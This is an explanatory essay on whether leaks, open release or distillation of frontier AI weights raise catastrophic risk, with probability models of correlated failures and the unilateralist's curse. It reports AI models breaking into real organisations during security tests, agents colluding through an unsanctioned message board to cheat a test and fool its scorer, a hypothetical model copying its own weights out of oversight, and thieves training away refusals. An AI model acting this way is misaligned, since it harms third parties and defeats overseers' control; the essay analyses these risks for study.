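# Does the Spread of Highly Capable AI Models Change the Risk Much?

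## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A holder of the model is anyone who has the weights and enough computing power to run and alter it without asking the developer. The leading AI companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Customers send requests and receive answers, while the company watches for abuse, filters both requests and answers, and closes accounts when necessary. Weights can still leak, which here means any loss the developer did not intend, whether by theft, by an insider or by accident, and the company cannot recall them afterward.

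A catastrophe could come from misalignment, where a model pursues aims that neither its developer nor its users intended, or from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A leak might raise the odds of both, but even people who take the danger very seriously disagree about how much.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Most of the positions appear in a short post by the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and in the replies to it, on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Stein-Perlman thinks people underrate the importance of securing model weights, even though they already consider it very important. He writes that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading company cannot keep critical models away from actors who will deploy them carelessly.

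Stein-Perlman's reason is that a thief can avoid or undo many safeguards. Monitoring, filters and account bans are deployment safeguards, which run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Control techniques watch and restrict a model that may be untrustworthy so that it can still do useful work, but they protect people only while the operator applies them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but a holder can train the refusals away again. The remaining options are properties that a careless holder would have little wish to reverse. He names alignment and perhaps unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. A developer that expects a theft therefore has to build a model that is safe even when someone else runs it, and he considers this much harder than building one that the developer itself can deploy safely.

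The reply that mentions "samples" is more pessimistic about developers. Its writer thinks that all the actors likely to deploy highly capable systems will simply scale up about as fast as they can, so a thief who did the same would not act very differently from the company that lost the weights. Proliferation, the growth in the number of actors who hold a model of a given capability, is still bad because "you get more samples from the distribution", but the writer does not expect it to change the probabilities drastically. The writer also argues that leaks could cut AI companies' profits by eroding their moat (whatever keeps competitors from taking their customers), and that this might plausibly matter more than non-proliferation. The writer still supports work on securing weights, especially in the long run, but disagrees with Stein-Perlman about how much harm proliferation does.

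We call this the sampling argument. The arithmetic supports it when the first developer is already so likely to cause a disaster that others can add little risk, or when a second attempt would tend to fail in the same cases as the first. Otherwise, extra attempts can quickly raise the total risk.

Another reply is that the greatest danger comes from whoever first trains a model past some threshold of capability. On this view, a leak only passes the model to someone who comes later and stays behind in several ways. One objection is that a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. The first-trainer argument therefore depends on the developer's lead (the time between when it reaches a capability and when others do) and on the developer doing something useful with that time.

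Several people objected to the wording of "approximately nothing else matters". One pointed out that the inference fails if other problems would each be enough to cause disaster, such as a lack of progress in steering superintelligent systems. The same sentence could be written about each of them, so it doesn't show that leaks matter more than the rest. Another objector described a way of surviving a leak. If making a system safe barely reduces its performance, and reasonable actors start with most of the world's computing power, they might simply compete with dangerous AI systems and keep their share of power. This assumes that attack is not too much easier than defence (the offence-defence balance). The same objector still thought the security of weights was underrated, and plausibly the most important thing to work on at present. Someone else commented, more mildly, that better models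 could also help companies protect weights, which may give them some extra time.

These replies to Stein-Perlman rest on conflicting assumptions, so they do not form a single case. The hope of outcompeting dangerous systems requires careful actors to hold most of the resources, while the sampling argument rests on the assumption that no such actors are in sight. Someone who accepts the sampling argument because they think every developer is reckless cannot consistently expect responsible developers to contain whatever a thief releases.

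Another commenter asked what sort of leak people had in mind. The commenter doubted that anyone but a sophisticated hacker could steal OpenAI's weights, and that such a hacker would go to the trouble just to post them on a public message board. The claim that leaks usefully cut profits depends on the weights becoming public, which would create thousands of holders and might hurt the company's sales. If one government stole them secretly, there would be only one new holder and the company would keep its customers. But the hackers most able to steal the weights have reason to keep the theft secret.

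### Four routes by which a capability spreads

A highly capable AI model's capabilities can spread to a new actor by four routes. The model's weights may leak, its developer may publish them on purpose, a competitor may train its own model on the first model's outputs, or another developer may reach the same capability unaided. What the new actor gets differs a good deal between these routes.

**Leak.** The thief gets a working model and its architecture, which is how the model's parts fit together. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty survey of attackers' motives, thinks the thief learns little else about how to build such a system. The stolen file does not contain the training methods. Banerjee allows an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, since a thief might extract trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader of the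 essay doubts even this, arguing that current frontier models do not reveal the insights behind their own training. Banerjee also mentions in passing that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets as well. This may matter more than the exception, because it means a break-in may give the thief more than the weights alone would.

A thief who has the file still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run it at the developer's scale. But the thief can remove the model's refusals by training it further. Banerjee calls the result a helpful-only model, which assists with whatever its holder asks, including mass surveillance and weapons development.

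On this account, the most valuable thing to steal is a model that the developer uses internally and has not yet released. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might leap ahead. This example directly answers the first-trainer argument, but it is hypothetical, and it works only if the country has the researchers and chips to benefit from the model.

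**Open release.** An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes for anyone to download, as Meta did with later versions of Llama and as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot do. Publishing gives everyone what a thief would get by stealing the weights, and it is just as irreversible. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter supporting the practice from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies, at a time when the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic did not sign, and issued a statement supporting open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

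The LessWrong post *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* argues that publishing models did not teach rivals how to build better ones in the cases its author knew of, including Meta's, because the models contained no particularly interesting insight into architecture or training. That fits Banerjee's view of stolen weights. But the argument is about particular releases and would not apply to a model built on an unpublished architecture.

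The programmer antirez considers leaks of closed models the real risk and open releases a lesser one. Companies publish open models after testing them, and after models of similar ability have been on sale for some time. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and a single person with access and the wrong goals could leak it. The contrast is fair only while open releases trail the best closed models, and it assumes that testing would have revealed the danger.

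In **distillation**, a competitor sends a model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original model's abilities without copying its weights. dshr (2026) compares the AI companies' position with that of websites that answer queries from an internal database, where a search engine's crawler could extract the entire contents with enough queries. The comparison is imperfect, because a crawler recovers the actual records, whereas distillation produces a different set of weights that behaves similarly in some respects.

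Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can take little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train other models. A commenter in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, estimates that this is between one and ten billion tokens (the word-fragments that models process), less than 0.1 per cent of what developers typically use in the first and largest stage of training. The commenter doubts that skill on the kinds of problems in that data would carry over to general ability. In the commenter's view, the bottleneck is producing good training data, and if somebody learns to produce such data for general intelligence, other models might pick up that ability easily too. DeepSeek had full access to R1 because it was distilling its own model. An outsider has to collect outputs through the developer's own service, where the developer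 can notice, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of doing this on a large scale. Anyone distilling a model also needs a model to train, chips and expertise.

In **independent training**, another developer gathers its own data and chips and reaches the capability by its own methods. It gets nothing from the first developer except the knowledge that the capability is possible and whatever research is already public. Server security can't prevent this. Independent training also sets the baseline for judging a leak, because if someone could soon obtain a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same purpose, the leak only gives them the capability sooner.

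### Leaks so far

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights publicly. In January 2024, an early version of a model by the French company Mistral also leaked online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a break-in. Both came through people outside the company whom the developer had trusted with the files, which is close to the danger that antirez describes. No catastrophe followed, but both models were weak by today's standards, so this is little evidence of what would happen if a frontier model leaked now.

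In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. They could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, and they were not holders in the sense used here.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a government that stole a model would want to hide the theft to avoid the diplomatic harm that Banerjee notes exposure would bring, and the victim might have its own reasons for silence. Banerjee describes how a developer could detect theft by training a model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on any suspicious model. This catches a thief who publishes the model or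 sells public access to it, but not one who runs it only in a closed data centre, where the developer cannot test it.

### Three meanings of "another sample"

In the sampling argument, each new holder counts as another sample, meaning one more chance for a model and its holder to turn out safe or dangerous. But "another sample" can mean another copy of the same model, another training run, or another human actor, and the strength of the argument depends on which is meant.

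A stolen copy of a model has whatever hidden aim training gave the original, or none if training went well. Copying the file does not create another chance for training to go wrong. A second copy still adds some exposure, because it runs for more hours and handles requests that the developer never thought to try, without the developer's monitoring. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances therefore has more opportunities to do so. Even so, for misalignment, the claim that a leak barely changes the probabilities is strongest in the case of copies.

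Each new training run starts from new random numbers, usually with different data and engineering choices, so it may produce a safe model where an earlier run produced a dangerous one, or the reverse. How often two runs fail together (the correlation of failures) is an empirical question, and similar methods may well produce similar flaws. A leak does not in itself add a training run, but it can lead to one if whoever holds the stolen model retrains it heavily or uses it to build a successor faster.

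The term can also mean another human actor, who brings new aims and a new level of competence and caution. This meaning matters most for misuse, because a perfectly obedient model is only as safe as the person giving the orders. In the sampling argument, "the distribution" covers the companies and governments likely to develop highly capable AI, and the premise is that they are all about equally hasty. Thieves, their customers and people who download a leaked file come from a different population. If that population is more careless or more malicious, a leak adds samples from a worse distribution, which the argument does not cover.

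The four routes add these things in different mixtures:

| Route | Another copy? | Another training run? | Another human actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Yes | Only if the holder retrains the model or builds a successor with it | Usually |
| Open release | Yes, in any number | Many small ones, as users adapt the model | Yes, anyone with the hardware |
| Distillation | No | Yes, partly shaped by the first model's outputs | Often not, as the distiller may already be a developer |
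| Independent training | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer is new to the field |

The first row includes the word "usually" because the thief could be the model itself, a case on Banerjee's list of attackers. A misaligned system might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors and keep running there. That would add a copy but no new human actor, and the one actor who could have switched the model off would no longer be able to.

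The number of holders is therefore a poor measure of how many draws a leak has added. A government that steals a model and runs it unchanged adds one copy and one actor, but no training run. The same file on a public website might reach ten thousand people. Their copies would all have whatever flaws the original training left, but each person would have their own intentions.

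## How much a second draw adds to the probability of disaster

The phrase "more samples" has a simple mathematical meaning if we count only draws that are separate chances of failure. Suppose each draw has the same probability p of ending in disaster, and one failure is enough. How much does the total probability of disaster rise when the number of draws, n, goes from one to two, or from one to a hundred?

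### Independent draws

Two draws are independent when knowing the result of one would not change our estimate for the other. In that case it is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. One draw is safe with probability 1 − p, two are both safe with probability (1 − p)², and n are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

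The probability of disaster over two draws is 2p − p². The first draw alone accounts for p, so the second adds p − p², or p(1 − p). The second draw changes the outcome only if it fails and the first one didn't.

A second draw adds p(1 − p) to the probability of disaster, which is largest when p is 50%, so it can never add more than 25 percentage points. When p is 10%, it adds 9 points, raising the total to 19% and nearly doubling the risk. When p is 90%, it also adds 9 points, raising the total to 99% and reducing the chance of avoiding disaster from 10% to 1%. Someone who thinks the first developer will probably cause a catastrophe therefore has as much reason to worry about a second draw, in percentage points, as someone who thinks it probably won't. Only extreme pessimism makes the second draw unimportant, as when p is 99% and it adds about one point.

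Small risks add up over many draws. A hundred draws at 1% each give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The total is below 100% because each draw adds less than the one before it. The hundredth adds about 0.4 points, since it matters only if the first 99 were all safe.

The sampling argument therefore cannot rest only on the premise that all developers are equally hasty. Equal haste gives each draw roughly the same p, but if ten companies each had an independent 50% chance of causing disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be 99.9%.

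The same formula applies to leaks. In a LessWrong debate about whether one AI project would be safer than several, a commenter imagined that hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single central project. With three projects, the hackers must divide their effort, so their chance of stealing each model might drop to 33%, but they would still have about a 70% chance of stealing at least one. The numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on the three projects having different defences and equally capable models.

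### Draws that tend to fail together

Correlation measures how far two draws depart from independence. Independent draws would both fail with probability p². The correlation r compares the actual probability with that figure:

r = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Dividing by p(1 − p) makes r equal 1 when the draws always fail together, because both then fail with probability p and the numerator is p − p². If the draws are independent, r is 0. Rearranging gives P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

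To find the probability that at least one fails, we add the two individual probabilities and subtract the cases that this counts twice:

P(at least one fails) = 2p − P(both fail) = p + (1 − r)·p(1 − p)

The second draw therefore adds (1 − r)·p(1 − p), which is the earlier result multiplied by 1 − r. The added probability is zero if the draws always fail together.

| Probability that each draw fails | Added by a second draw, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
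|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.0 points | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 25.0 points | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.0 points | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

When p is 10% and r is 0.5, the second draw fails with probability 55% if the first fails, but by then the disaster has already happened. If the first is safe, the second fails with probability only 5%. The second holder's overall chance of failure is still 10%, but more of its failures come after a disaster has already happened than if the draws were independent, and those failures don't raise the probability of disaster.

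People who work on AI safety usually see correlated failures as a problem, because they make it more likely that every safeguard fails at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection. With ten holders of a capable model who each fail 10% of the time, correlation instead lowers the risk, because a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. The probability of disaster is 65% if their failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

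Engineers call these cases parallel and series systems. TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains that a parallel system fails only if all its components fail, and a series system fails if any component does. Layers of protection around one model are in parallel, while several holders, any of whom could cause a catastrophe, are in series.

A high r reduces the risk that a second holder adds at a given p, but it may have the same cause as a high p. If every developer relies on techniques that share a weakness, a single developer's safeguards are likely to fail together, which makes even the first draw more dangerous.

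Correlation can also be negative, so that one draw tends to fail where the other is safe. In the extreme case at p = 10%, the two draws never fail together, and the second adds 10 percentage points instead of the 9 it would add if they were independent. This small effect disappears with many draws, because the members of a large group of holders cannot all tend to fail where the others are safe. *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021), a statistics paper, notes that the lowest possible correlation between interchangeable yes-or-no events approaches zero as their number grows.

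### An example with two possible worlds

Draws may fail together partly because we do not know how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a hard one where each draw fails with probability 90% and an easy one where each fails with probability 5%. The draws are independent within each world, but nobody knows which world we are in.

The average risk of a single draw is 47.5%. To find the risk from several draws, we apply the formula for independent draws in each world and average the results. Treating the draws as independent events at 47.5% each gives a very different answer:

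| Number of draws | Hard world | Easy world | Average of the two worlds | Independent draws at 47.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 9.8% | 54.4% | 72.4% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 96.0% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92.3% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |

The second draw adds about 7 percentage points to the probability of disaster, compared with 25 if the draws were independent. In the hard world, the first draw has usually caused a disaster already. If the first draw turns out safe, the probability of the easy world rises from 50% to about 90%, and our estimate of the probability that the second draw causes a disaster falls from 47.5% to 13%.

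This is the best version of the sampling argument. A person can be very unsure whether AI will go well and still consistently believe that a second attempt adds little risk, because most of their fear is that we live in a world where any attempt would probably go badly.

Many other situations have the same mathematical form. *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (2013) states the relevant theorem, by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It covers endless sequences of yes-or-no events whose order doesn't affect the probabilities. Any such sequence behaves as if somebody picked a hidden failure rate at random and then made independent draws at that rate. In the example the hidden rate is either 90% or 5%, but there could be any number of possible rates. Someone who considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would put the risk at 50% for one draw, 67% for two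 and 83% for five.

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder to handle than others. Even if the teams work independently, their programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The probability that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate, a measure of how much it differs across inputs. In a worked example, one program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. Results from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program were also strongly inconsistent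 with independent failures. How strongly the failures of AI models are correlated is a separate empirical question.

The same formula gives an r of about 0.72 for the two worlds. But r describes only pairs of draws, so it doesn't determine the probability of disaster over many draws. Suppose instead that with probability 0.72 all draws share a single outcome, which has a 47.5% chance of being a disaster, and that otherwise each draw independently has a 47.5% chance of disaster. The average and the correlation are unchanged, and two draws still give a 54.4% probability of disaster. But fifty draws now give 62%, compared with 96% for the two worlds.

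The difference comes from the best case. In the easy world every draw still carries a 5% risk, so enough draws will produce a failure. In the second version there is a large chance that no draw ever fails, however many people try. For a leak to one government, the correlation between two draws may be all we need to know. If the weights end up on a public website, we also need to know whether the risk per holder in the good case is zero or merely small, because ten thousand independent draws at a 0.01% risk each give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

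### The general form and its assumptions

All the two-draw results above are cases of one rule, which needs neither equal holders nor independence:

Added risk = P(first holder avoids disaster) × P(second holder causes one, given that the first avoided it)

The rule holds because a second holder can change the outcome only if the first has not already caused a disaster. It also separates two beliefs that the sampling argument does not distinguish. A person who expects the first developer to fail thinks the first factor is small. If that developer has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, even a reckless second holder can add no more than 10 percentage points. A person who thinks all models succeed or fail together believes the second factor is small. These two people would change their minds for different reasons. In the first person's view, better safety work by the leading developer would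 increase the added risk, because a thief would be more likely to have the chance to cause a disaster that the developer had avoided.

The simpler formulas rest on assumptions that may not hold for a leak.

If the second holder is more dangerous than the first, the 25-point limit no longer applies. For example, a developer with a 10% chance of failure and a thief with an independent 90% chance give a total risk of 91%, of which the thief adds 81 points. Whatever the correlation, a more dangerous second holder adds at least the difference between the two risks. Two events can always occur together only if they are equally likely, and an appendix to *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a finance paper, proves the exact limits on their correlation, r, when they are not. For risks of 5% and 30%, r can be no higher than about 0.35. Even then, the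 riskier holder adds 25 points, because at most 5 points of its 30% can overlap with the developer's failures. The sampling argument therefore depends on the claim that thieves would behave much like developers.

**The formula for n draws assumes that one failure is enough to cause a disaster.** If safe AI systems could contain a dangerous one, some failures would not become disasters, and the formula would overstate the risk. In the extreme case, a disaster would require every holder to fail. Adding a second independent holder would then make the world safer, because if each had a 10% chance of failing, the risk of disaster would fall from 10% to 1%. Correlation between their failures would raise the risk, as it does with layers of protection. At r = 0.5, it would be 5.5%.

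**A fixed number of draws.** Nobody knows in advance how far stolen weights will spread, and putting the average number of holders into the formula overstates the risk. Suppose a leak has a 90% chance of staying with one government and a 10% chance of reaching a thousand people, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The average is about 101 new holders, and the formula turns that into a 64% risk. The correct figure is about 11%, because almost all of that average comes from the unlikely case in which the weights become public. In this example, preventing that case would remove most of the danger, even if the government kept its copy.

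A leak adds a second draw, but it might also change the first, either by making the developer hurry or by reducing its profits and slowing it down. Suppose the developer's risk is 20%, and a thief would cause a disaster in 10% of the cases where the developer doesn't. The leak raises the total from 20% to 28%. If the developer also rushes and its own risk rises to 25%, the total is 32.5%. If the developer becomes more careful and its risk falls to 10%, the total is 19%, slightly lower than with no leak. So in this example, the claim that leaks help by cutting profits is right only if lower profits reduce the developer's own risk by almost half, to below about 11%.

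### The unilateralist's curse

So far, a draw has failed by chance, but more holders can also raise the risk through mistakes of judgement, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody. Each actor wants to take the step only if it would do good overall, but can misjudge this. A harmful step will happen if just one actor is too optimistic about it, and a larger group is more likely to include such an actor. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

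One of their historical examples concerns the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the help that publication would give to countries that wanted the bomb.

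In the mathematical model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one actor wrongly gets a positive estimate, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for independent draws. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor takes the harmful step about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor takes it rises to about 50% with four actors and about 82% with ten.

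The same formula applies to random model failure and to the curse, but the causes differ. With random model failure, a holder may judge the risk correctly and still be unlucky, and two holders who do the same thing may get different results. In the curse, the step has the same value whoever takes it, and the actors differ only in what they believe about it. Sharing information can therefore prevent the mistake, whereas agreement between holders would not make an unreliable training method safe. The curse also does no harm when the step is a good one, because a larger group is then more likely to include somebody willing to take it.

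The curse weakens the claim that a copy of the same model adds no new risk. Suppose a developer finishes a model, suspects that it is dangerous and decides not to deploy it. If an identical copy is then stolen, its new holder may decide that it is safe enough to use. Perfect correlation between copies makes the added risk zero only if the first holder would have run the model in much the same way, and the sampling argument rests on that assumption. A leak can therefore add more risk when the developer is more willing to hold back.

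Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which well-meaning actors make themselves less likely to act alone. They might share their reasoning, defer to an institution, hold a vote or demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

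A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that sufficiently rational actors would do some of this without being told. Your decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably have a bad impression of the step, which is a reason to distrust your own good one. But if everyone reasoned this way and never acted, you could no longer learn anything about their impressions from their inaction, and you would be right to trust yours again. The solution is for people with a good impression to act only some of the time.

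The post's example has 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who consider good and bad outcomes equally likely beforehand. Each actor who gets the impression that the outcome will be good should go ahead about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, at least one of them would then take a harmful step about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each simply followed their own impression. Adding more actors would hardly change the 43%. A majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

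Thieves are badly placed to use any of these remedies. They can't vote with people they don't know exist, and a holder who wants to adjust for the number of others has to estimate that number. A secret theft hides that number from everyone, including other thieves and the developer. The model also assumes that all the actors want what is best for the world, which probably doesn't hold for people who steal AI models.

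Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks society often deals with the curse well enough in practice. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a possible drug does little harm, because later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three.

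Another objection is that the principle of conformity might not have improved the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors have this doubt themselves. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it carries less weight for a step that could cause a global catastrophe. Civilisation has survived all its past mistakes, so we can learn little from history about the harm from one it would not survive.

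## Whether copies and rival models fail together

When two draws have a correlation of r, the second adds only 1 − r times the risk it would add if the draws were independent. Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophes, since none has happened, but researchers have measured how often smaller failures coincide. How often they coincide depends on whether the second model is an identical copy of the first, a modified descendant, or a model that somebody else trained separately.

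### Hubinger's argument that AIs will be about equally aligned

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced AIs in use at any one time will probably all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. He reasoned that because training an advanced model costs far more than running it, its developer will deploy many copies instead of training a new model for each job, and most other organisations will buy or license it. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign model will train its own, but it will probably copy the method that has already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. He also expected developers to use their first advanced model to help build the next one, whose alignment will tend to be similar.

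If Hubinger is right, almost all of the risk depends on whether the first advanced model is aligned. Aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist at the same time, so a leak would spread either a safe model or one that was already likely to cause a disaster under its developer's control. Hubinger was not writing about theft, but his reasoning would support the high r that the sampling argument requires.

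A leak does undermine one step in his argument. He expected that more reckless organisations would eventually be able to train an equivalent of the first advanced AI. He thought the best models would be so far ahead by then that the latecomers' systems probably wouldn't pose an existential risk. But a thief gets the current model without that delay.

Several people who replied to Hubinger accepted that developers would use similar algorithms, but doubted that the resulting models would be similarly aligned. One expected the differences to come from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a particular use. Another asked whether anything stops people from fine-tuning an aligned system into a misaligned one, and guessed that developers would use similar learning algorithms but end up with different trained models.

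Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do almost any task, fine-tuning just directs it to the right task and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do what people ask. This is plausible for a customer who wants help with accounting, but much less plausible for someone who has the model and sets out to change its aims.

He also expected misaligned goals to be similar from one training run to the next. He thought that training that goes wrong tends to produce simple or quick substitutes for what the developer wanted, and that the training process affects which substitute emerges more than chance does. Some research on large neural networks is consistent with this view, finding that past a certain size, networks trained on different samples of data make increasingly similar predictions. But two models that agree on almost all inputs can still differ in a rare case that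 matters.

The commenter who raised fine-tuning also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but for a different reason, that people would work to make them safe. That reason doesn't apply to a thief who makes no such effort. A reader could agree with Hubinger's forecast for the AI industry and still expect a stolen model to be an exception.

Another commenter compared AIs with military aircraft. Rival air forces flew similar biplanes in the First World War and similar metal monoplanes in the Second, because competitors tend to settle on whatever works. Someone replied that the Manhattan Project developed two different atomic bombs at once because its scientists weren't sure which would work better. The aircraft comparison is a good reason to expect rival AIs to have similar designs, but the dispute is about whether similar designs lead to similar aims.

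### Identical copies

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same tendencies and respond to a given input in the same way, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. They can still behave very differently because their inputs can differ. They may have different instructions, tools and stored memories, and after hours of work on a task each will also have its own history.

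Some of the best evidence comes from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of the models, an internal research model, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

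Anthropic later restarted that model from several points in the record of the incident. In most of the reruns it carried on with the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked the same real company in four runs. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A third model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from that run, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to identify a real system than the copy working on the task had been.

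Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Outcomes varied even between runs with the same weights and the same situation. If runs are independent at the 30% rate, the chance that at least one ends in a harmful action is 66% across three runs and 97% across ten. In this respect, copies resemble draws from a single hidden failure rate, so one copy behaving well doesn't mean that the next one will.

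A developer already runs a great many copies, however, so a new holder's copies add to a large number. Suppose a flaw appears once in a billion tasks, the developer's copies do 100 million tasks a day, and a thief's copies do 100,000. The developer would expect to meet the flaw in about ten days, and the thief in about 27 years. If the thief uses the model for the same kinds of tasks as the developer's customers, almost any accident that could happen to the thief will happen to the developer first.

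This is a strong argument for the sampling view, but it applies only to situations that the developer's copies also meet. A thief might give the model orders that the developer's filters would block, or leave it to run a long military or criminal operation unsupervised. We could learn more about the model's flaws from a hundred thousand such tasks than from another hundred million ordinary ones. Even extensive testing can miss a whole type of situation. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe.

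The same behaviour can also have different consequences depending on who runs the model. The Claude models in these tests kept their safety training but ran without the protections that Anthropic puts around its public models, roughly as a newly stolen model would. Anthropic found that the filters on one public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. A failure that the developer's filters would block could therefore lead to a break-in if a thief were running the model.

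Copies might also start out safe and go wrong later. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a dangerous aim might arise in one copy during use and then spread. The model could pass its tests before release because the aim appears only in rare circumstances, such as during an unusually ambitious real-world task. The affected copy might influence others through shared code or internet posts, or by secretly changing their instructions and memory files. Long-term goals are especially likely to spread because a copy that pursues one has a reason to recruit others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the same possibility for models that initially aim only to score well.

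The closest real example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as a case of an odd trait spreading during use. It considers such spread the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile in the near future, but still quite unlikely with current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company safety documents Redwood discusses, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview explicitly addressed the problem.

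Putting AI agents in separate environments may not make their failures independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments worked together through an unsanctioned message board. They found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results. This was cooperation on a task rather than the spread of a hidden ambition.

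If misalignment mainly spreads between copies in this way, a theft makes the two holders' risks more independent. The thief's copies run on other computers, with their own shared files and instructions, so a problem that develops among one holder's copies might never reach the other's. It could still spread between them over the internet.

### Descendants of one model

A holder can also retrain the weights, and the copy may then no longer behave like the original. Several experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three retrained models, one each for medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and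 the sports model 27.3%.

The models could have failed at similar rates but on different prompts. A second test in the same paper examined this more directly, using fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measuring how retraining changed their relative probability. In nine out of ten held-out pairs, all three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer. However, the medical model had written those answers, so the test could miss failures specific to the other two.

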